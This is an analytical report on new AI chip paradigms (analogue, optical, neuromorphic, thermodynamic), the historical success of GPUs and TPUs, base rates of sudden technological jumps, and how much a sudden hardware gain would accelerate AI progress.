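Conductances drift after an analogue chip is programmed. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports that the accuracy of unmodified image-recognition models collapses as the memory cells age. With a correction method, these models lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy over the period tested, though a language model with 1.7 billion weights lost more. The correction requires extra digital operations, and digital circuits can end up using the most energy and space on an analogue chip.

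Training on analogue chips is even harder than inference. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that training tolerates less noise and that constantly rewriting the weights wears out the cells that store them. Analogue chips therefore suit trained models, whose weights no longer change. Even if these chips succeeded, they would probably make AI cheaper to run long before they made it cheaper to train.

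Chen and colleagues are more positive about efficiency. They write that in-memory designs, including digital ones, now have the best energy efficiency and computing density available. But they add that scaling to larger models remains a significant challenge, and that noise and drift are largely unsolved in many of the newer memory technologies.

### What a hundredfold saving is worth

Suppose a company advertises an analogue multiplier that uses 100 times less energy than a digital one. At full speed, an H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), counting the whole chip, for each multiplication and the addition that goes with it. Assume that 60% of this, or 0.84 picojoules, is for arithmetic, and that the rest is for memory traffic and other digital work that the new chip must still do. This assumption favours the analogue chip, since moving data now takes more energy than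 computing with it, according to Chen and colleagues. The analogue multiplier would use 0.0084 picojoules for the arithmetic.

The chip also has to convert its inputs from digital to analogue and its results back. *Photonics for Sustainable Computing* (2024) explains that optical chips need these conversions because there is no optical memory yet and because the chips cannot efficiently perform the nonlinear steps between a network's layers.

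*Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) lists a 10-bit converter that uses 100 milliwatts to make a billion conversions a second, or 100 picojoules per conversion. If it converts the results from a grid with 256 rows and 256 columns, each conversion covers the sum of 256 products, so the energy per product is 0.39 picojoules. For the inputs, *Photonic Neuromorphic Accelerator for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) gives 243 milliwatts for 50 billion conversions a second, or 4.9 picojoules each. Each input serves 256 columns, so converting the inputs adds 0.02 picojoules per product.

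| What is counted | Digital chip (picojoules) | Analogue chip (picojoules) | Analogue advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.84 | 0.0084 | 100 times |
| Arithmetic and conversion | 0.84 | 0.42 | 2 times |
| Everything | 1.40 | 0.98 | 1.4 times |
| Everything, with 12-bit results | 1.40 | 6.8 | 0.2 times |
| Everything, with 8-bit results | 1.40 | 0.61 | 2.3 times |

Precision matters because, where random noise sets the limit, each extra bit takes about four times as much power, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026). Adding two bits multiplies the energy for converting results by 16, and the analogue chip then uses about five times as much energy as the GPU. Using fewer bits helps, but as long as 40% of the original energy use remains, efficiency can't improve more than 2.5-fold, even if arithmetic and conversion used no energy.

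If a better design stored the weights in the grid and so eliminated three quarters of the remaining memory traffic and digital work, the advantage would rise to 2.5-fold with 10-bit results and about sevenfold with 8-bit ones. A sevenfold advantage would be commercially important but still far short of 100-fold.

Estimates for whole systems also tend to be modest. In *Photonic Neuromorphic Accelerator for Convolutional Neural Networks*, the optical system needs up to 37 watts, including the laser, converters and a supporting GPU. A GPU alone needs 50 watts, so the saving is at least 26%. Andrulis and Suriyakumar (2024), in *Architecture-Level Modeling of Photonic Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, modelled optical chips together with their memory and found that conversion and memory can take a significant share of the energy. Reducing both improved efficiency by up to three times. *Towards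 Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) reports much higher throughput for optical designs than for electronic chips, but describes their energy efficiency as only "competitive". *Photonics for Sustainable Computing*, however, predicts gains of several orders of magnitude.

Some of the largest published gains depend on a weak comparison. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* claims 220 to 330 times less energy per operation than advanced Nvidia GPUs. Excluding the conversion electronics, its chip uses 36.5 picojoules for each multiplication and addition, about 26 times as much as an H100 at full speed. The claimed ratio therefore implies that the GPU uses 8,000 to 12,000 picojoules, which is plausible only if it is almost idle, for example when running one very small network. The optical chip might still use less energy for that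 job, but data centres keep their GPUs much busier.

### Chips that imitate brains or exploit random noise

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which send a brief pulse only when their combined input reaches a threshold. Circuits that receive no pulses use almost no power. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and ran on about 70 milliwatts. In 2024 Intel said that systems based on its Loihi chips could do some AI and optimisation tasks with 100 times less energy than conventional processors. It installed the largest of these systems, which has 1.15 billion neurons, at a US national laboratory for use in research.

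Some neuromorphic chips are on sale, mainly for small devices such as sensors. In 2025 BrainChip offered a plug-in board for $249. Chips for AI data centres cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Neuromorphic chips save the most energy when most of their circuits are inactive, as in a camera pointed at an empty room. Standard language models mostly multiply dense matrices, which uses nearly all of the circuits.

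Thermodynamic chips are the newest family. Electrons in a circuit jitter at random, and chip designers normally try to suppress this noise. A thermodynamic chip uses it to draw random samples, which many image generators and statistical methods need in large numbers. In October 2025 the startup Extropic estimated that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The estimate rested on simulations and a very easy image dataset, so it is weak evidence about large models. The first test chips are too recent to call the family a success or a failure.

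### How graphics processors won

A central processor, or CPU, has a few complex cores that finish a single task quickly. A graphics processor has many simple cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers at once. This suits video games, where the colours of millions of pixels can be calculated separately, and matrix multiplication, where the entries of the result can be too.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained neural networks on an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card, and on a dual-core CPU. The card was 13 times faster for a network with 0.6 million weights and 73 times faster for one with 45 million, processing a million training examples for the larger network in 29 minutes instead of 35 hours.

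Raina and colleagues first had to reorganise the training because moving data on and off the graphics card was so slow. When the card multiplied two matrices of 1,000 rows each, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time. They therefore kept all the weights on the card and loaded the training examples in large batches.

A year later, Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel (2010) tested the same model of card against one of the company's four-core CPUs in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*. When they tuned the code for both, the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average over 14 tasks. It was 3.9 times faster at matrix multiplication and slower at two tasks, one of them sorting. They concluded that many earlier claims of speedups of 10 to 1,000 times had compared tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code, or a fast GPU with a laptop CPU.

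Raina and colleagues had used well-tuned matrix software on the CPU, so untuned code is not the whole explanation for their result. Their timings suggest that something other than the amount of arithmetic was also slowing the CPU on large networks. When the number of weights grew about ninefold, from 4.2 million to 36.9 million, the GPU's running time grew 7.5-fold but the CPU's grew 31-fold. If the CPU's running time had grown only in proportion to the number of weights, the GPU's lead would have been about 19-fold, and a CPU with four cores might have halved that.

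Intel's test had weaknesses of its own. In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, mrb pointed out that the test compared a two-year-old card with a recent CPU, and that Intel had repeatedly delayed its own graphics processor. But Lee and colleagues also left out the time needed to move data to and from the card, and this omission favoured the GPU.

Adoption took several more years. In 2012, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues at Google still used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for three days to train a network with a billion connections (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). That same year, three researchers in Toronto trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards and won the field's best-known contest by a wide margin. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls this a tipping point. In 2013, a group that included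 Ng trained a network as large as Google's on three GPU servers.

The average gain of 2.5 times in Intel's 2010 paper was a fair summary of its 14 tasks, but it hid the result for the task that mattered most for neural networks. A reader at the time could easily have concluded that GPUs were overrated. Even a fourfold gain was valuable from a card that cost a few hundred dollars and fitted into an ordinary computer. GPUs also kept improving. The GTX 280 of 2008 had a peak speed of 0.93 trillion operations a second, and the H100 of 2022 reached about a thousand times that, at lower precision.

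### Google's TPU

Google considered special-purpose chips for its data centres as early as 2006 but decided that it could run the few suitable programs on spare capacity almost for free. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google then designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months.

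The TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. The weights stay in place while the inputs flow across the grid, and each multiplier adds its product to a running sum and passes the sum on. This saves energy by reducing reads from large memories, which take much more power than arithmetic. The TPU also uses 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually accurate enough for inference. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

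A new chip design has, at least once, suddenly made an important AI task more than ten times faster. On six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and GPU in the same data centres and performed 30 to 80 times more operations per watt. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) reports that Norman Jouppi compared the improvement to jumping seven years ahead, or about three generations of chips.

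The comparison favoured the TPU in some ways. Google ran the GPU, an Nvidia K80, without its faster "boost" mode because of power and cooling limits, and the K80 had no special support for 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia replied in 2017 that its newer P40 was twice as fast as the TPU. But slow memory limited the first TPU's speed on four of the six networks, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's type of memory would have tripled the speed it achieved. The TPU did only inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

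The TPU's lead later shrank as Nvidia added matrix-multiplying circuits to its own chips. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports an independent test on a large language model in which Google's seventh-generation TPU delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. That is a useful saving for a company that spends billions on chips, but it is far smaller than the TPU's lead in 2015. A competitor can copy much of the gain from specialisation if both companies use the same silicon technology.

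Google is still expanding its TPU business. It announced four new TPU systems in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). 刘 (2026), in *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？*, reports that TPUs have nearly 100 customers and that in April Google began selling them for use in other companies' data centres.

Google's figures for its first TPU, a chip from 2015, can also be used to check claims for optical chips. At its peak, the TPU performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second on about 40 watts, or 2.3 trillion per joule. *What is next for LLMs?*, a review of optical computing, concludes that the best optical systems beat electronic ones by orders of magnitude, but it lists Google's TPU at 0.2 trillion operations per joule. Any advantage based on that entry would be about 11 times smaller if it were calculated from Google's figures instead.

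### Why two families succeeded

Manufacturing is the clearest difference between the chips that succeeded and the alternatives. Gamers were already buying GPUs by the million, which paid for the factories and for each new generation. The TPU had no such market, but it was an ordinary digital chip that existing factories could make, and Google was a guaranteed customer. Superconducting logic and memristors needed new manufacturing methods. Lightmatter's optical processor still required 50 billion transistors alongside its million optical components.

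Software mattered too. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for general-purpose programming on GPUs, in 2007. Google designed the TPU to plug into its existing servers and run programs written in TensorFlow, its own AI software, so developers could move their work across quickly. CUDA remains a barrier for competitors because companies that leave it usually have to adapt their programs. That barrier may be getting lower. 刘 writes that in October 2026 Google released software that lets programs written for PyTorch run on TPUs without being rewritten.

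GPUs and TPUs also suited the arithmetic that neural networks need, and did it accurately enough for existing networks to work. They benefited from every improvement in silicon, so the other families had to outperform chips that kept getting better.

This fit was partly luck. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the argument to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Its large, regular matrix operations ran well on GPUs, which attracted investment and better tools, and these attracted more researchers. Neuromorphic chips might therefore be excellent for kinds of AI that nobody has had much reason to develop. That is a good reason to fund research on them, but weak support for a claim that they will speed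 up AI soon, because somebody would first have to find a model that suits them and show that it competes with the Transformer.

Two successes are too few to show which of these factors mattered most. But the TPU suggests that a chip can succeed without an existing mass market if it uses existing factories and has a large buyer.

### Scorecard

The dates below mark the first prominent claim or working chip, and in some cases researchers had proposed the idea much earlier.

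| Family | Start | Claimed gain | Position in late 2026 | Time to wide use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting logic | 1960s | More than 10 times faster | IBM cancelled it in 1983; startups are trying again | Not in about 60 years |
| HP's memristor computer | 2014 | About 80 times less energy | Never sold | Never |
| Optical multipliers | 2017 | 1,000 times less energy | Demonstrations; commercial systems due in 2027 | Not in 9 years |
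| Analogue in-memory chips | 1989 | Up to 100 times less energy | Startups and research chips | Not in 37 years |
| Neuromorphic chips | 2014 | Up to 100 times less energy | Research systems and small devices | Not in 12 years |
| Thermodynamic chips | 2025 | 10,000 times less energy | Early test chips | Too early to judge |
| Graphics processors | 2006 | 10 to 70 times faster | The most widely used AI chips | 6 to 8 years |
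| Digital neural-network chips (TPU) | 2013 | 15 to 30 times faster | Millions in use | 2 years inside Google, about 10 elsewhere |

The start date for graphics processors is the date of an early paper, cited by Raina and colleagues, on running image-recognition networks on them. Counting from Raina and colleagues' own 2009 result would shorten the wait to between three and five years.

Two of the eight families have succeeded, or two of seven if thermodynamic chips are excluded, and both are digital silicon. None of the five older families that rely on different physics or imitate the brain has come into wide use in AI. These five are not fully independent cases, because many analogue in-memory chips use memristors, and optical and neuromorphic chips have had far less time to do so than superconducting logic and analogue in-memory chips. The shortest wait in the table, two years, was for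 a conventional digital chip that Google designed for its own data centres and software.

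## How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

Eight families of chips are too few to show how often technologies improve suddenly, and even the two that succeeded took years to spread. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas of technology, from pyramids to superconductors. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, lists ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead, and 53 events with smaller or less certain effects.

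### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of sudden progress from readers, acquaintances, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers then looked for a measure with usable data, such as cotton ginned per person per day, and avoided measures that nobody was trying to improve.

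AI Impacts measures a jump as the time the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress, minus the time that actually passed. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

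The same calculation gives much smaller numbers for technologies that already improve quickly. The table shows how many years of progress a sudden gain equals on a slow trend, on a trend that doubles every two years like Moore's law, and on one that grows 3.3-fold a year, which is Emberson's estimate for the world's total AI computing capacity.

| Sudden gain | 2% a year | Doubling every two years | 3.3-fold a year |
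|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35 years | 2 years | 7 months |
| 10 times | 116 years | 6.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 times | 233 years | 13 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 349 years | 20 years | 5.8 years |
| A trillion times | 1,395 years | 80 years | 23 years |

On a trend that doubles every two years, the 15- to 30-fold speedup of Google's first TPU equals eight to ten years of progress, so AI Impacts would probably not have counted it. Even a trillionfold gain would be too small for AI Impacts to call it "large", though it would transform AI. Forecasters can't use these statistics to estimate the chance of a tenfold jump in computing power, because they leave out jumps equal to less than ten years of progress.

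The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the past. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But Royal Navy ships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

### The ten events

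| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
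| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump, and 20 had a jump of some kind. AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and says its results are at best "a loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. Even that bound is uncertain, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

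Many of the jumps had little practical value. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and that the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was a poor weapon. Of the 88 jumps of ten years or more, 73 were in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's performance had two jumps in total, neither large. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same amount of destruction. By the same reasoning, the record for number of qubits or for speed at one operation is more likely to jump than the cost of training a model.

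Some jumps happened because a fast-improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks observers could have predicted the similar jump that missiles made in 1957, because rockets were improving faster than planes and any missile with enough range had to be very fast. A quantum computer could cause a jump in the same way if it improved for years while too unreliable to be useful and then became reliable enough, though anyone tracking its error rates would have some warning.

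Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year.

### Sempere's list of 50 technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about sudden jumps. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had "big" discontinuities, including printing, aluminium production, radar and nuclear weapons.

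Sempere's rate is below AI Impacts' 32%, but it is more surprising because Sempere had not gone looking for technologies with jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had called the base rate for all technologies "extremely low", and Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had previously thought. Sempere guessed that a thorough investigation would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust, which would lower the rate to 8%.

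In the online discussion, a member of the AI Impacts team objected that some of Sempere's categories were very broad. "Robotics" contains many more technologies than "condoms", so it is likely to include at least one jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere sorted the list by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones. With only 12 big jumps and one person's judgement of breadth, this doesn't settle whether broad categories make big jumps look more common than they are.

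Commenters also disagreed about what to measure. Sempere counted petroleum, whose use took off after about 1850. One commenter replied that consumption always rises quickly when a better product replaces a worse one, and that the relevant question is whether heating a home or travelling a long distance suddenly became easier. Another thought the exercise nearly useless, because with enough hindsight people can find a smooth measure of almost anything, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict how surprised people will be. A claim about computing power is easier to test, because forecasters can agree on a measure in advance.

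Commenters also disagreed about how to treat jumps caused by spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives, and radar improved quickly because governments spent heavily on it during the war. One commenter wanted to separate such cases from technical surprises, since outsiders can estimate how much anyone is likely to spend. The commenter calculated that when AI projects cost about $100 million, a secret trillion-dollar project would have put AI computing a little under four years ahead of its trend. Others replied that spending had caused several of the jumps AI Impacts identified, and that a secret project was possible. For a new kind of computer, money and technical progress are hard to separate, because a convincing laboratory result would attract investment.

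The chance of a big jump at a particular time, such as during the takeoff, is also much lower than the 24% chance of one at some point in a technology's history.

### Did new hardware break any computing trend?

None of AI Impacts' 38 trends measures the speed or price of computers. The two about AI had no jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stands out. The image-recognition network AlexNet was only a few years ahead, but its contest had just two earlier years of results, too few to establish much of a trend.

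Communications technologies offer better evidence about new hardware. Optical fibre replaced copper in transatlantic cables after 1980, yet total transatlantic capacity grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018. The telegraph is the clearest counterexample, because it carried short messages across the Atlantic at a speed that ships, on their past trend, would have taken thousands of years to reach. But the first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

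In computing, Sempere listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made today's chips possible, as a possible big jump. One commenter replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced. Another cited data from the economist William Nordhaus in which computations per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959.

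Price records for computer parts are smoother still. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses 38 years of prices for transistors, 37 for DRAM memory chips and 20 for hard disks. On average, transistor prices fell by 39% a year, DRAM prices by 36% and hard disk prices by 44%. A typical year differed from the average by only six to ten months' worth of progress. No single year could have had a jump worth more than about five years of average progress, because one such jump would have made the overall variation larger than it was.

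The record contains no clear case of new hardware suddenly breaking a computing trend, but it mostly covers improvements to silicon chips and magnetic disks. No computer based on different physics replaced silicon during the period it covers, so these data can't show what would happen if one did.

### How well trends predict

If technologies usually stay close to their trends, extrapolating those trends should give accurate forecasts. Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each one, they picked a past date, fitted a trend to the six years of prices before it and forecast the years after it. They repeated this for every possible date, producing 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

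In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast, measured in logarithms of price, is

K² · (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a year's random shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the trend. The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second grows because a small mistake in the estimated trend matters more the further ahead one looks. The real errors were larger than this, apparently because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction.

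A ten-year forecast based on 37 yearly price changes predicts that transistor prices will fall by a factor of 148. By the corrected formula, the typical error is a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, which is equivalent to only 2.3 years of progress. The typical error is equivalent to about four years of progress for DRAM and about seven for solar panels, which improve more slowly.

Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes break, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Their sample may make technology look more predictable than it is, because they dropped 13 technologies that had shown no clear improvement and had no prices to record for technologies that never reached the market. The results are more useful for predicting how silicon will improve than whether a new kind of chip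 will succeed.

Other studies mostly agree. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, but a simple exponential trend over time did almost as well. Using data up to 2009, the paper forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (expected error range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (0.4 to 11). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) got a similar result for 51 products. The two methods tend to agree because production usually grows exponentially. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), forecast costs were somewhat higher than actual costs, but the difference was not statistically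 significant.

Progress looks much jumpier when measured on individual product specifications. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, analysed 1.74 million records of electronic components. They counted an advance whenever the best products on sale improved by more than about 26% on one specification, such as memory speed. In the 29 specifications they examined closely, 49 of 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement on average, partly because the periods were chosen to begin with an advance.

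These findings fit with smooth overall trends because the steps are small. On a trend that doubles every two years, a 26% gain equals eight months of progress. The timing of the steps is also hard to predict. When M'Hamdi and Jeong added 20 indicators, such as the number of products and competition among manufacturers, to a model that used only past progress, its forecasts got worse.

### Publicised breakthroughs

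Journalists' and experts' predictions of breakthroughs have done much worse than trend extrapolation, although predicting breakthroughs is harder. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) checked 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had named between 2001 and 2005 as likely to have a profound effect on the economy and daily life "soon". Seven were too vague to assess. Of the other 33, only four had annual sales above $10 billion, mostly by 2015, and 14 had sales below $100 million. The magazine missed eight technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones and cloud computing.

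New kinds of computer hardware did poorly on the list. Universal memory, nanowires and quantum wires all sold less than $100 million a year, and silicon photonics, which puts optical components on silicon chips, sold less than $1 billion.

Sales are a crude test, and ten to fourteen years may be too short. Natural language processing, which was on the 2001 list, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion, but Funk's count came before large language models. Funk also notes that an earlier study judged more than 40% of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 technology forecasts successful. That study used a different test, so a stricter standard may explain part of the gap between 12% and 40%.

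### What to count

| Unit | What happened | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Trend chosen as promising (AI Impacts) | At least one large, robust jump | 32% |
| Technology from a general list (Sempere) | At least one big jump | 24%, or about 8% large and robust |
| New data point in a trend (AI Impacts) | It was a large, robust jump | 1.4% |
| Trend in one year (AI Impacts) | A large, robust jump | 0.1% |
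| Component specification in one year (M'Hamdi and Jeong) | An advance of more than about 26% | 11% |
| Publicised breakthrough (Funk) | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

These figures measure different things, and confusing them can greatly change a forecast. The 32% figure covers the whole histories of trends, some of them thousands of years long, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular trend will jump ahead by more than a century of progress within the next ten years. At 0.1% a year, that chance is about 1%. AI Impacts' data contain about six times as many jumps of ten years or more, including uncertain ones, which suggests a chance of roughly 6% over the same period. On a trend that doubles every two years, a jump of that size would be a gain of at least 32-fold.

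The yearly rate is sensitive to the starting date. Sempere found an average wait of 1,055 years between the first mention of a technology and its first big jump, or a rate of about 0.1% a year. Leaving out printing and counting from no earlier than 1750 cut the average wait to 88 years, or a rate of about 1% a year. Both rates are based only on technologies that eventually had a big jump, so they are too high for a technology that may never have one.

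Large jumps can be rare for any one technology and still be common across many technologies. If 100 independent trends each have a 0.1% chance of a large jump every year, the chance that at least one jumps within ten years is 63%. A real and spectacular example is therefore weak evidence that the next publicised chip will also jump ahead of its trend.

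## What a sudden gain in hardware would do to the pace of AI

If a chip based on a new paradigm did ten times as much AI work per dollar as its rivals, it would put AI companies about a year and a half ahead of current trends, but only once they had enough of the chips. Replacing most of the world's AI hardware could take longer than the takeoff.

### How many years a gain is worth

If a trend grows by a factor of g each year, a sudden gain by a factor of G equals log G / log g years of growth. The result depends heavily on which trend the forecaster uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

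| Gain | On the price-performance trend | On the training trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 10 times | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times | 11.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 17.3 years | 4.3 years |

The two columns differ because AI companies have increased their training runs mostly by spending more. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training computation. Without the sudden gain, chipmakers would have needed 5.8 years to offer the same computing per dollar, but an AI company would have needed only 1.4 years to reach the same size of training run, because it would also have bought more chips. The shorter figure is the better guide to the pace of AI as long as spending keeps growing.

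Spending may not keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the annual growth in computing spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If budgets stopped growing, training runs would grow only as fast as price-performance, and a tenfold gain in hardware would equal almost six years of that growth. A hardware breakthrough would therefore matter most after the spending boom ends.

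A tenfold gain is worth less for running models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, as software and hardware have both improved. At those rates, a tenfold saving equals between four months and a year of progress.

Ordinary chips can also improve fast enough over short periods to look like a new paradigm. According to Epoch AI, price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced earlier chips. The 49% figure is an average over both periods. Its 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%, so a tenfold gain equals 4.5 to 7.5 years of progress at the average rate.

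### When only part of the work gets faster

These conversions assume that the new chip speeds up everything. If it speeds up only a fraction f of the work, by a factor of s, Amdahl's law gives the total gain:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Under Amdahl's law, if a chip does half the work ten times faster, the whole job gets 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the job would only be twice as fast.

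In an example from GMI Cloud, a company that rents out GPUs, a chatbot takes 0.14 seconds to produce the first token of a 500-token answer and 10 seconds to produce the rest, at 20 milliseconds per token. The wait for the first token depends mostly on the speed of arithmetic, and the rest depends on the speed of memory. A chip with infinitely fast arithmetic and the same memory would therefore save at most 0.14 seconds, or 1.4% of the wait, while a chip with memory ten times faster would finish in 1.14 seconds, almost nine times sooner. These figures are for a single user, and faster arithmetic would help more on a chip that batches many users' requests.

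The same law applies to a whole company. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, projects how a leading AI company would divide its computing power in late 2027. Research experiments would take 35%, training runs 20%, generating synthetic training data 20%, serving customers 20%, and running the company's AI researchers about 5%. A chip that could only do inference, like most analogue designs, might take over the last three, or about 45% of the total. If it did that work at a tenth of the cost, the company could do 1.7 times as much overall. If a chip instead cut only the cost of the main training runs to a tenth, the company could do 1.2 times as much.

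### Speed, energy and memory

A tenfold improvement in energy use is worth less than a tenfold improvement in speed, unless power is scarce. Dean projected that in 2026, computing power equal to one H100 would cost about $20,000 over its lifetime and draw 700 watts, including the data centre's overhead. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity would cost about $2,000. A chip that used no energy but cost as much to buy would cut the total by only about a tenth.

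The energy saving is worth far more to a company that can't get a bigger grid connection. If each chip used a tenth of the energy, the company could run up to ten times as many on the same connection, provided it could afford them. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, now ranks hardware by how many AI agents it can run per megawatt, because available power increasingly limits AI capacity.

Better memory would relieve a more immediate shortage. While a model works through a long task, the chip has to store intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations strain the capacity of the chip's fastest memory. Larger memory would let each chip handle more tasks or longer ones, and faster memory would let it produce each answer sooner.

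Memory is also the largest cost, accounting for 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The logic dies that do the arithmetic accounted for 13% to 14%, so components would cost about a seventh less if logic dies were free. The quantum memory advantages proved in 2026 would not help with the memory shortage, because they reduce the memory needed for certain learning problems but don't make it cheaper to store a language model's weights.

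### From a working chip to a larger stock

Factories would have to make the new chip in large numbers, and recent shortages have been in the parts around the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how advanced packaging, which closely joins logic and memory, held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027. All three big memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

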